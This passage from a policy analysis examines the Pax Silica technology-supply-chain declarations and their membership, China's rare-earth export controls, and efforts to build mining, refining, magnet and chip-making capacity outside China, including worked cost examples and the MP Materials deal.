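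The Lithuanian copy is undated, so it is uncertain when the text changed. The copy must date from after the launch, and Lithuania was considering it as a prospective member. In June 2026 the Estonian government described the initiative's aim as reducing "excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers", which is weak evidence that the softer wording was already circulating. The edits would also have addressed several European concerns from that spring, when the European Commission was discussing the initiative with the State Department. It is plausible that American officials softened the text to bring in the EU, but no public document confirms this.

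There is also no sign that the founding members signed the later text. If they did not, governments that joined at different times have signed different texts, and only the earlier group promised to keep countries of concern out of its networks. This mostly makes it harder to say what a member has agreed to, though it would be a serious legal problem if the texts were treaties.

### From seven signatories to 25

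Seven countries signed at the first summit in Washington (The Korea Times, 2025). Some accounts give a higher number because they count everyone who attended. NE Global, for instance, lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the first signatories, although the Emirates signed a month later and the Netherlands in June. Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, attended as guests.

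| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February | India | 10 |
| March to May | Sweden, Finland, the Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| Late June | Ten, including the European Commission, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama | 24 |
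| 31 July | Italy | 25 |

India did not attend the first summit even as a guest, and Indian commentators worried that it had missed its chance to help shape the chip supply chain. It later signed the Declaration on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari's explanation for this quick change of position starts with access to technology. India would have needed licences for advanced chips under the Diffusion Framework, while the Declaration offered trusted partners the full stack without a licensing requirement, at least for the time being. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. The Declaration does not assure countries that adopt US technology that it won't be arbitrarily withdrawn, and Bhandari advises Washington to give that assurance.

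Much of Europe joined at the second summit, in June. France had opposed the idea most strongly, calling the initiative an attempt to "colonize" Europe. According to NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China*, France and several other governments asked who would govern Pax Silica, how it related to the G7, and whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. After talking to the State Department, the Commission replied that the Declaration was a political statement with no effect on internal EU decisions.

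The European Commission's notice *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to European "tech sovereignty", shortly after the Commission adopted a package of laws with that aim. Both sides of the European argument had a point. The Declaration takes no legal power from Brussels, but the French feared dependence on American suppliers, which can grow without any legal commitment.

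The Netherlands had attended the first summit without signing and, according to the Atlantic Council, declined to join for months despite repeated American requests. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines made the country the most valuable European recruit. Dutch officials and companies worried about further limits on ASML's sales to China, but signing gave Washington no new legal power over the company. The MATCH Act, the bill before Congress on servicing machines in Chinese fabs, would restrict ASML far more.

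Counts of signatories from the June summit vary. Jewish Insider reported 22, while Helberg gave a total of 24, according to Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* in the Global Times. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the State Department named ten new members that week. With the fourteen earlier signatories, that makes 24, which supports Helberg's figure.

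Italy joined on 31 July, and its foreign ministry's announcement stressed the transatlantic partnership. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, gives the most recent full count, with 25 signatories by August 2026. Some lists also include El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal, which would raise the total slightly. These totals count the EU as one signatory alongside its member states.

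Taiwan has never signed Pax Silica. It took part in the first summit, and the Atlantic Council describes it as a non-signatory partner. Some counts still include it. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an essay by Bean for ORF America, a Washington think tank, describes the grouping as 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Most signatories do not recognise Taiwan as a state, which may explain why it takes part without signing. Signing creates no obligations, so Taiwan loses little legally by staying outside, but it has no formal place in a group whose plans depend heavily on Taiwanese factories.

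### The AI Opportunity Statement

On 25 June 2026, during the second summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Its signatories favour AI policies that promote growth over strict regulation. According to ITIF, the statement is meant to widen access to AI, increase its development and deployment, and improve digital infrastructure.

News reports often treated the two texts as one. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* presented the 35 signatures as an expansion of Pax Silica, although it put membership at 24. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) announced that Estonia had signed the declaration on AI and become an observer in Pax Silica. Estonia had not signed the supply-chain Declaration, so it counts among the 35 but not the 25.

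Helberg said the new statement expressed the idea that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". That same month, however, the US Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. When The National asked about this, a State Department representative said that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Helberg said the government had been careful about releasing advanced models so that friends and partners would not come under attack.

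The safety argument may well be right, but it confirms Bhandari's concern about arbitrary withdrawal. Washington had promised only to "endeavor" to give its partners the full stack, and it kept the power to decide when they could have the most valuable part.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 Helberg hosted what the State Department called a Founders Retreat, where ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, India, Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Australia. These ten, none of them in the EU, were also the first to sign the original Declaration, so the retreat divided early members from later ones.

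The new declaration defines sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, which the 2025 Declaration mentioned without defining. According to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix), sensitive technologies include software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the components, raw materials and production methods behind them. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, logistics networks, communications, energy systems and digital platforms.

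These definitions are so wide that almost anything used to make or move a chip could fall into one class or the other. The attention to ports is probably partly due to the war with Iran, which stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks earlier in the year. In March Helberg spoke of what happens when "the chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports" become the battlefield.

Helberg told the Financial Times that a chip's design technology, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. He said the new text mattered because its signatories had agreed to treat the security of all three as a shared responsibility. A government might therefore tell its partners before it sells a port terminal or when it discovers a theft of chip designs, but the signatories have not specified any such duty.

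They did propose five working groups, which Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists as covering:

- policy that encourages innovation
- the adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The working groups are the closest thing Pax Silica has to permanent institutions. The last of them could eventually produce a common list of controlled goods like CoCom's, but no such list exists so far. 凤凰网 notes that the declaration creates neither a shared control list nor binding export restrictions against China, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) also reports no immediate limits on trade.

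According to Bureaucracy Times, the signatories did not specify how they would carry out their commitments or how Congress or the public could judge the results. A Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but the request appears in explanatory material and may not become a legal requirement.

The Financial Times reported on 16 November that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were also expected to sign that week, but they do not appear to have done so. On 25 November the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still referred to the United States and nine participants, and Bureaucracy Times listed the same ten in an article dated 17 November but published on 3 December. Neither publication was following up on the European plans, so both could have missed a later signature. Some EU members thought the American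 proposals were too broad and feared losing control over technology policy, as they had in the spring, which may explain any delay.

Until the Netherlands and Germany sign, the shared responsibility that Helberg described does not cover ASML or the German companies that supply its optics and lasers.

### How much of this is new

The Elcano Royal Institute judged the original Declaration to be mainly a signal. It found no new chip policy in the text, which presented existing export controls, subsidies and bilateral deals in grander terms. The US State Department claimed more for it, saying at the launch that countries were organising for the first time around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets. That claim is about diplomacy, so it does not contradict Elcano's point about policy.

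The United States has since added some concrete measures, including plans for an investment fund, an industrial zone in the Philippines and faster cargo checks in Panama. The Declaration requires none of these, and the United States could have pursued each through a bilateral deal. Elcano's reading of the Declaration therefore still holds a year later.

Elcano's account of the membership has proved less accurate. It thought Washington had left out India and most of South-East Asia because they had no frontier capabilities in any critical stage of the supply chain, and that Washington preferred to deal with individual European countries rather than the EU. India signed within about ten weeks of the launch, the Philippines in April and the European Commission in June. Other members, such as Panama and Costa Rica, are even further from the technological frontier.

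The Atlantic Council thought Pax Silica was new in choosing members for what they could contribute. Besides the manufacturers, miners and energy producers, the Council pointed to Singapore as a hub for connections and American technology firms, Israel and Britain for chip design, and Sweden for 5G equipment. Some later members also fit this pattern. Chile has copper and lithium, and Panama has its canal.

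Bean reports criticism of Pax Silica for excluding Canada and Mexico, lacking focus and centring on the United States, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Canada has large mineral reserves and attended the first summit, so its absence from the signatories probably has more to do with politics than with what it could supply.

The Atlantic Council also named three things the initiative lacked. One was money for refining in the countries that mine the ore, without which members would keep relying on outsiders for minerals. Washington has partly responded by admitting more mineral producers and announcing that its fund would support critical minerals. But new refineries need more than the admission of new members, and Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the planned $250 million Congress had approved or the State Department had spent.

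Another gap was skilled labour. The think tank proposed an agreement to let clean-room engineers, power-plant operators and materials scientists move among member countries, with joint training and mutual recognition of qualifications. None of the five working groups is dedicated to this.

It also called for common standards, so that an AI product approved in one member country would be ready for sale in another. The State Department offers "concierge" help to signatories buying American AI, but this does not resolve differences between their rules. The AI Opportunity Statement points towards lighter regulation, but light rules can still be incompatible. The working group on innovation policy could take up the problem.

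### China's response

The Chinese government objects to the idea of a closed group. After the San Francisco signing, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive small circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* accused the ten governments of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of customers.

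Chinese commentary aimed at Europe has focused on the United States. Ding Chun, who directs the Center for European Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Tao that membership could expose European firms to American extraterritorial rules and push them to buy more American technology. His second warning is the stronger one, because American rules already affect European firms without Pax Silica, as the cases of ASML and Nexperia show.

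Helberg replies that the dependence on China came first. When India signed, he described the Declaration as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times. He had already rejected a "purity test" for partners that had done business with China. The membership partly supports his position. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the China-sponsored World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and no Pax Silica text requires signatories to stop trading with Chinese companies.

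The original Declaration weakens his case, because its signatories did seek to keep countries of concern out of their networks, and few readers can have doubted that this meant China above all. The later version is easier to defend. The newspaper is probably right that replacing Chinese suppliers will be expensive, as Morgan Stanley's estimate for Tesla's robot suggests. But it omits the rare-earth controls that China announced two months before the first Pax Silica summit, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to accept that expense.

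## Mining and refining outside China

AI hardware contains a lot of copper and tiny amounts of several obscure metals. China refines most of the obscure ones, and since 2023 its Commerce Ministry has built a licensing system that lets officials decide which foreign buyers get them. The United States and its partners are now paying for mines, refineries and magnet plants elsewhere. So far they have planned many more mines than plants to process the ore, although China controls more of the processing than of the mining.

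### What the hardware needs

Gallium goes into chips that convert power efficiently inside server racks, and into the lasers that send data between racks. Germanium goes into optical fibre. Rare-earth magnets go into cooling pumps, fans and disk drives, and they position wafers inside chip-making machines. Chip factories use tungsten for the plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above them. That wiring is copper, as are a data centre's power cables and much of its transformers.

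| Mineral | Usual source | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | By-product of refining bauxite | About 99 per cent of primary production |
| Germanium | By-product of smelting zinc | About 79 per cent of production |
| Magnet rare earths | Rare-earth mines | 60 per cent of mining, 91 per cent of refining, 94 per cent of magnets |
| Tungsten | Tungsten mines | About 80 per cent of mining |
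| Copper | Copper mines | About half of smelting capacity |

The gallium and tungsten figures come from the US Geological Survey, the germanium figure from Rhodium Group, and the rare-earth figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA figures are for 2024 and cover only the four elements used in magnets, which is why the mining share is lower than the 69 per cent Elcano gives for all rare earths.

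China is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals in the IEA's 2025 outlook, and Indonesia is the largest refiner of the other, nickel. China's average share is about 75 per cent, according to Firstpost.

A country that mines ore but can't refine it has to sell the ore to someone who can. Refineries are hard to build outside China partly because they cost more. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook*, published in July 2026, estimates that building a refining project outside the dominant country costs from 20 per cent to more than 150 per cent more, and running it costs about 50 per cent more. Equipment and skilled workers are also concentrated in a few countries. For example, only one or two specialist firms supply the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity.

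### Germanium, from zinc smelter to fibre

Zinc ore contains traces of germanium. When a smelter extracts the zinc, most of the germanium collects in the residues, which a specialist plant can treat to make a concentrate. The plant reacts the concentrate with hydrochloric acid to form germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that it distils until almost no impurities remain.

A fibre maker burns the vapour of this liquid together with a silicon compound, which leaves layers of fine glass soot. The soot with germanium goes in the core, because germanium raises the refractive index of glass, which is how much the glass slows and bends light. Light in the core reflects off the boundary with the outer glass and stays inside. The maker fuses the soot into a solid rod, heats the rod and draws it into many kilometres of fibre.

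AI data centres need far more of this fibre than older ones did. One rack of AI processors can use dozens of times as much as a conventional server rack, according to Rhodium Group.

Supply responds slowly to that demand because germanium brings in only a small part of a zinc smelter's income. A high germanium price rarely justifies smelting more zinc, though it may lead a smelter to recover germanium it used to throw away. Smelters outside China are also struggling. Mining companies normally pay smelters a fee to process their ore, but the IEA reports that fees for zinc and lead have turned negative, so smelters now depend on selling by-products. If they close, the supply of germanium will fall too.

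Rhodium suggests that large cloud companies' demand for fibre could support more germanium production in the United States, Canada and Belgium. In December 2025, the South Korean smelting company Korea Zinc announced a $7.4 billion smelter in Tennessee, backed by the US government, where it plans to recover gallium and germanium. Funding a whole smelter may increase germanium supply more than funding germanium production alone.

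### Neodymium, from ore to magnet

Neodymium passes through more stages. A mine crushes the ore and concentrates the rare-earth minerals, and a chemical plant dissolves the concentrate. The plant then separates the rare earths, which are chemically nearly identical, by stirring the solution with an organic liquid that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. It repeats this in hundreds of linked tanks until it has separate streams. Most magnet makers use neodymium together with praseodymium, so refineries usually sell the two as one mixed oxide, known as NdPr.

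Another plant turns the oxide into metal by passing a current through molten salt. A magnet maker melts the metal with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin strips, grinds them to powder and presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up. Heating then fuses the powder into a solid magnet.

Without dysprosium or terbium, a magnet in a hot motor can lose its magnetism. To use less of these expensive elements, makers often coat a finished magnet with them and heat it, so that the elements spread along the boundaries between the magnet's grains. The IEA found only one supplier of the equipment for this process outside China, with a reported price more than ten times higher than that of Chinese suppliers.

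Dysprosium and terbium come mostly from clays in southern China and Myanmar, not from the hard-rock mines that produce much of the world's neodymium. Opening more mines in California or Australia therefore helps less with the supply of these two heavier elements. Jackson and Parodi report in *US set to narrow its rare earth gap, others not so much* that the West will still rely on China for 91 per cent of its heavy rare earths in 2030.

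By 2035, existing and announced projects outside China could mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year, according to the IEA, but could refine less than 40,000 tonnes and turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets. Unless more processing capacity is built outside China, much of the new ore will be made into magnets in China.

### China's export controls

China introduced its main controls in five steps, mostly in response to American restrictions or tariffs.

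| Date | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, molybdenum and three other metals | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them | In force |
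| October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, equipment, technology, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The April 2025 controls did the most damage. Exports of the seven elements and their magnets fell sharply for two months, the IEA found, and some carmakers cut or stopped production. Exports recovered after China granted licences, but a price gap remained. In 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. A European magnet maker therefore pays far more for dysprosium than a Chinese competitor, even when it gets a licence.

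### The 0.1 per cent rule

In October 2025, China's Commerce Ministry issued Announcement No. 61, a rule on foreign-made goods. It covered listed products, including certain magnets and the parts, components and assemblies that contain them. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to ship such a product to a third country if controlled rare earths of Chinese origin made up 0.1 per cent or more of the product's value. Neodymium does not count towards this threshold because China has not put it on the control list.

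Suppose a factory in Germany makes a $500 motor for a data-centre cooling pump and exports it to the United States. The threshold is 0.1 per cent of the motor's value, or 50 cents. If the magnets contain four grams of Chinese dysprosium at $250 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth $1 and the factory needs a licence. One gram would be worth 25 cents, which is below the threshold. But at a European price five times higher, that gram would be worth $1.25 and the factory would need a licence. China's restrictions raise prices abroad, so they could make the rule apply to more products.

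Washington has long applied a similar test to foreign goods with American parts, usually with a threshold of 25 per cent, which would be $125 for the German motor. Shaping Tomorrow's *Suspended, Not Dismantled* (2026) cites the view that China modelled its rule on American practice and made it much stricter.

Two other parts of the announcement affect AI more directly. Officials would decide case by case on applications to supply AI research with potential military uses or makers of advanced chips, defined as logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers. The rule also covered magnets and materials made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if the ore came from outside China. A new refinery in Vietnam or Kazakhstan that bought its process from a Chinese company would need Beijing's permission to export.

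### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend the newest restrictions. According to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, the United States would put off its Affiliates Rule for a year, and in return China would do the same with the measures it had announced on 9 October. China had thus used its minerals to win relief from American technology controls. Washington also dropped a threatened 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods (Fortune, 2025).

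The truce left the April 2025 licences in place, so China could still slow supplies without announcing anything. American companies have complained all year that they do not get enough. In January 2026 China tightened controls on exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses. In July its Commerce Ministry began rewarding people who report illegal mineral exports. According to Shaping Tomorrow, reportable conduct includes letting a foreign government check, without Chinese authorisation, how a buyer uses the goods.

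The suspension was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 24 September, shortly before a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a two-month extension to 10 January, according to IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, later said the governments had first agreed on two six-month extensions but chose the shorter period because of doubts about compliance.

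On 6 November Greer and Bessent told China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, that Beijing had to start delivering the minerals it had promised. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that China raised its own "serious concern" over new American trade restrictions. Three days later the Commerce Ministry confirmed that China would extend its suspension of new rare earth controls until January (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

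Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not agree to extend their pact beyond 10 January. Greer said a further extension depended largely on the volume and pace of rare-earth shipments, and that he expected both to improve. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) also reports him as saying that Xi accepted that China needed to respond to American licence requests.

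Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that on 24 November China extended the suspension of its gallium and germanium ban until 27 January. Its ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The Chinese and American presidents may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

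Two-month extensions complicate planning for a new refinery. If China allows exports, prices outside the country should fall and a new plant looks like a bad investment, but if it stops them, manufacturers need a plant that has not been built yet.

### Six ways to support a new producer

Suppose a refinery outside China needs $110 per kilogram of NdPr oxide to cover its costs and pay its investors, but the market price is $70. Nobody will build it without help. Governments have six main tools for closing the gap or reducing the risk, and they differ mostly in who pays.

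With a price floor, the government guarantees the producer a minimum price and pays the difference whenever the market price is lower. The cost to taxpayers rises as the market price falls. The IEA considers price guarantees best suited to small, concentrated markets with few viable projects, such as rare earths, and suggests awarding them through competitive tenders.

An offtake agreement is a buyer's commitment to purchase future output, which a developer can show to a bank. It guarantees a sales volume but does not close the $40 gap unless the buyer also agrees to a higher price. New producers often struggle to get these agreements because buyers want proof that a plant can make the right quality before they sign, and the plant can't be built until they sign.

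A government equity stake gives a company money without adding debt and lets the state share in any profits. It suits mines better than refineries, because a mine's main problem is the cost of construction, while a refinery has to operate on thin margins every year. It also makes the government part-owner of a company it regulates.

A stockpile creates demand while the government is filling it and gives users a buffer later. The IEA estimates that holding a year's exposed imports of magnet rare earths for all countries outside China would have a net cost of only about $200 million. In February 2026 Trump announced a much larger American reserve of critical minerals, Project Vault, with about $12 billion in public loans and private money. But selling from a reserve lowers the price, which hurts the new producers that the original purchases helped.

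A tariff would have to be about 57 per cent to raise the price of imported oxide from $70 to $110, and the buyer would pay it. Domestic magnet makers would then pay $110 for oxide that their foreign competitors buy for $70, so the government would have to tax imported magnets too, and probably imported motors after that.

A preferential trade bloc extends the same protection to a group of countries. Members trade freely with one another and charge duties on cheap minerals from outside, so a refinery in one member country is protected from those imports across the bloc. On 4 February 2026 the State Department hosted a ministerial meeting on critical minerals with delegations from more than 50 countries. Vice-President JD Vance proposed such a bloc at the meeting, with reference prices at each stage of production and adjustable tariffs to maintain them. FORGE, a new forum initially led by South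 Korea, replaced the Minerals Security Partnership at the same meeting.

Vance's proposal to set prices at each stage addresses the problem of motors and magnets in theory, but the members would still have to agree on the prices. Australia sells ore and would gain from high prices, while Japan and Germany buy minerals for their factories and would prefer lower ones.

The extra cost to consumers would be small. Rare earths make up about 40 per cent of the cost of a magnet but less than 1 per cent of the value of a car, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of the car. Magnet makers have more reason to object, because they have to pay the higher price first and may not be able to pass it on.

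### The MP Materials deal

In July 2025 the US Defense Department used several of these tools at once to support MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California. The department bought $400 million of preferred stock, which with warrants could give it about 15 per cent of the company and make it the largest shareholder. It also lent MP $150 million to separate heavy rare earths and guaranteed an NdPr price of $110 a kilogram for ten years.

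If the market price is $70 a kilogram, the government pays MP $40 a kilogram, or $40 million for every 1,000 tonnes. MP wants Mountain Pass to produce roughly 6,000 tonnes a year, which would bring the annual payment to $240 million. If the price reaches the $110 floor, the government pays nothing. Once MP's new magnet plant is running, the government also receives 30 per cent of anything above the floor, so at $130 it would receive $6 a kilogram.

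That magnet plant should open in 2028 and bring MP's total capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. The Defense Department promised that it or commercial customers would buy all the plant's output for ten years, and guaranteed the plant at least $140 million a year in earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

The price floor weakens one of China's best defences against new producers, which is low prices. NdPr prices more than halved between early 2022 and early 2024, which made it hard for new producers to raise money. If Chinese producers pushed the price from $70 a kilogram down to $50, they would add $120 million to the annual American bill on 6,000 tonnes without reducing MP's income. They would also lose $20 on every kilogram of their own, much larger, output.

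The guarantee's drawback is that it covers only one company. A competitor without a price floor has to sell at $70 while MP gets $110, and may find it harder to raise money than before. Guaranteed earnings also give MP less reason to cut its costs. A tender among several producers might have corrected this.

### What the new plants produce

Mountain Pass used to send most of its concentrate to China for refining but stopped in 2025. It produced 721 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the third quarter of that year, a record at the time. MP also makes magnets in Fort Worth, Texas, with a planned initial capacity of about 1,000 tonnes a year. The Canadian company Neo Performance Materials opened a magnet plant in Narva, Estonia, in September 2025, with a planned first-stage capacity of 2,000 tonnes.

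Lynas, an Australian company, is larger. It mines in Western Australia, does much of its refining in Malaysia, and produced about 6,600 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the year to June 2025. In May and June 2025 it made its first separated dysprosium and terbium, which hardly anyone outside China had produced commercially.

The leading country's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, according to Enlit World's report on the IEA's outlook. For other minerals, however, the top refiner's average share rose from 70 to 72 per cent over the same period.

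Magnet production outside China is much further behind. China makes more than 200,000 tonnes of magnets a year, so even the 10,000 tonnes MP Materials plans to make would replace only a small part of China's output. MP's output may be enough for the American military and some data-centre equipment, but not for the car industry.

Rare-earth mines take about eight years to develop on average, but processing plants can be quicker. MP expects to open its second magnet factory three years after signing the deal, although specialised equipment from outside China can take years to arrive. The fastest gains before 2030 will therefore probably come from plants that process ore from existing mines.

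### Japan since 2010

Japan has been trying to secure rare earths from outside China for longer than any other country. In September 2010, when it was buying roughly 90 per cent of its rare earths from China, its coastguard arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands. Shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo.

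Japan's government responded with stockpiles, recycling and subsidies for companies that could use less rare-earth material. In 2011 a state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, then a struggling developer, in return for a long-term share of its output. Japanese support kept Lynas going when prices collapsed a few years later. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell to about 60 per cent over the following decade. According to the IEA, Japan's total rare-earth demand is 30 per cent below its 2010 level.

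If China's share fell from 90 to 60 per cent and total demand fell by 30 per cent, Japan now needs the equivalent of 42 per cent of its 2010 demand from China (0.6 × 0.7), down from 90 per cent. That is less than half as much, but still a serious dependence after fifteen years of effort.

Most of what Japan still buys from China is hard to replace, because Lynas had no separated dysprosium or terbium to sell until 2025. China's export controls of April 2025 and January 2026 covered both elements. Seth (2026), in *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*, reports that Japan was still short of supplies in July, months after the truce restarted exports elsewhere. Japan's experience supports the case for long-term public backing of a supplier, but also suggests that governments should begin with the heaviest elements.

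### Cost, pollution and raw ore

The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths to the world outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, nearly half of it for refining. It also estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if Beijing fully applied its rare-earth controls. On those figures, the investment would pay for itself if it had a 1 per cent chance of preventing the loss of one year of that production.

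The comparison somewhat overstates the case for the investment. The $6.5 trillion is the value of the production exposed, not a forecast of losses, and companies would find some substitutes. A total embargo would also do China serious harm, so a partial one is more likely. But even if the loss were only $650 billion, a 10 per cent chance of avoiding it would justify the spending.

Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but the IEA warns that they have paid out much less. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025 as companies became more cautious.

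Pollution is harder to solve with money. Miners extract heavy rare earths from clay by pumping chemicals into the ground, and acid can leak into rivers and soil. Many rare-earth ores also contain thorium and uranium, which end up in the waste. China's costs are low partly because it tolerated this damage for years. Lynas has faced protests and tighter licence conditions in Malaysia over its radioactive waste. Handling waste properly makes a refinery more expensive, which is another reason a price floor may have to last for years.

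Countries with minerals complain that richer partners want their ore but keep the profitable work for themselves. Latin America mines about 40 per cent of the world's copper but, apart from lithium, refines only about a fifth of the main energy minerals it produces. The IEA estimates that more local processing could raise the value the region earns by nearly 50 per cent, to about $220 billion a year by 2035. Chile and Argentina, both signatories of Pax Silica, would have much to gain.

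Some governments are pressing companies to refine ore locally rather than waiting for them to offer. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to force companies to build smelters there, and it is now the world's largest refiner of nickel. Chinese companies supplied most of the money and technology. China is still the easiest source of a refinery for a mining country that wants one soon, so the United States and its partners will have to compete with Chinese offers if they want the refined metal as well as the ore.

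## Chip factories, their machines and the dependence on Taiwan

The allies have the kind of advantage in chip-making that China has in refining. Their firms are the only practical suppliers at several steps between a circuit design and a finished AI processor, and since 2022 their governments have used this position to hold back Chinese fabs. The allies' own supply has a serious weakness, because most leading-edge production is in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

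### How allied firms make an AI processor

Chip designers lay out circuits with software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from Siemens EDA, a German-owned company run largely from the United States. In May 2025 the US government began requiring export licences to supply this software to China, then lifted the rule in early July as part of a deal that also covered rare earths. A ban on this software takes effect slowly because installed copies usually work until their software licences expire.

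Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's silicon wafers, and Japanese firms make roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced photoresists. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan used this position against an ally, South Korea, by tightening export licensing for photoresist and two other chip materials. Korean fabs kept running, but the South Korean government funded domestic substitutes, and the two governments did not settle the matter until 2023.

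A lithography machine then prints the circuit. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly k₁ × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) with an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 43 nm. ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, so their limit is about 12 nm. Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" label generations of chips and do not match the size of any feature.

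EUV light is hard to make and handle. ASML's machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the resulting plasma gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses.

A fab without EUV can still make 7 nm chips by splitting each dense pattern over several DUV exposures. The extra exposures take machine time and add alignment errors, which reduce the yield (the share of chips that work). In a simple model, the yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres.

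Manufacturing defects reduce the yield of large AI chips far more than that of phone chips. A standard wafer holds about 65 large AI dies of 8 square centimetres each. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of them work, or about 29 per wafer. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 20 per cent work, or about 13. The same increase in defects lowers the yield of a 1-square-centimetre phone chip only from 90 to 82 per cent. Designers can make some faulty AI chips usable by switching off the defective sections.

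TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge processors, and Samsung and Intel are its only real competitors. To move a design from TSMC to either of them, engineers have to redo the layout for the new process and test it, which usually takes a year or more.

Memory makers build HBM by thinning memory chips, connecting them with vertical copper wires and stacking eight, twelve or more on a base chip. SK Hynix, the largest HBM supplier, has TSMC make the base chips for its newest generation, HBM4, so part of the South Korean supply also depends on Taiwan.

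For the final packaging, TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. Only a few companies can do this at scale. In 2023 and 2024, a shortage of this packaging capacity limited Nvidia's output more than a shortage of processors did.

### Banning a machine and banning its upkeep

The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the more advanced DUV machines, and Japan added 23 kinds of chip-making equipment to its control list that year. The American rules also restrict sales, but go further by stopping American companies from supporting machines already in advanced Chinese fabs.

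A sales ban limits how many machines a chipmaker can have but leaves the existing ones running. It also gives chipmakers that expect a ban a reason to buy early. Rhodium Group found that foreign toolmakers' sales to China surged in 2023 and early 2024, while the allies were still tightening their rules. Chinese buyers probably stockpiled some of those machines.

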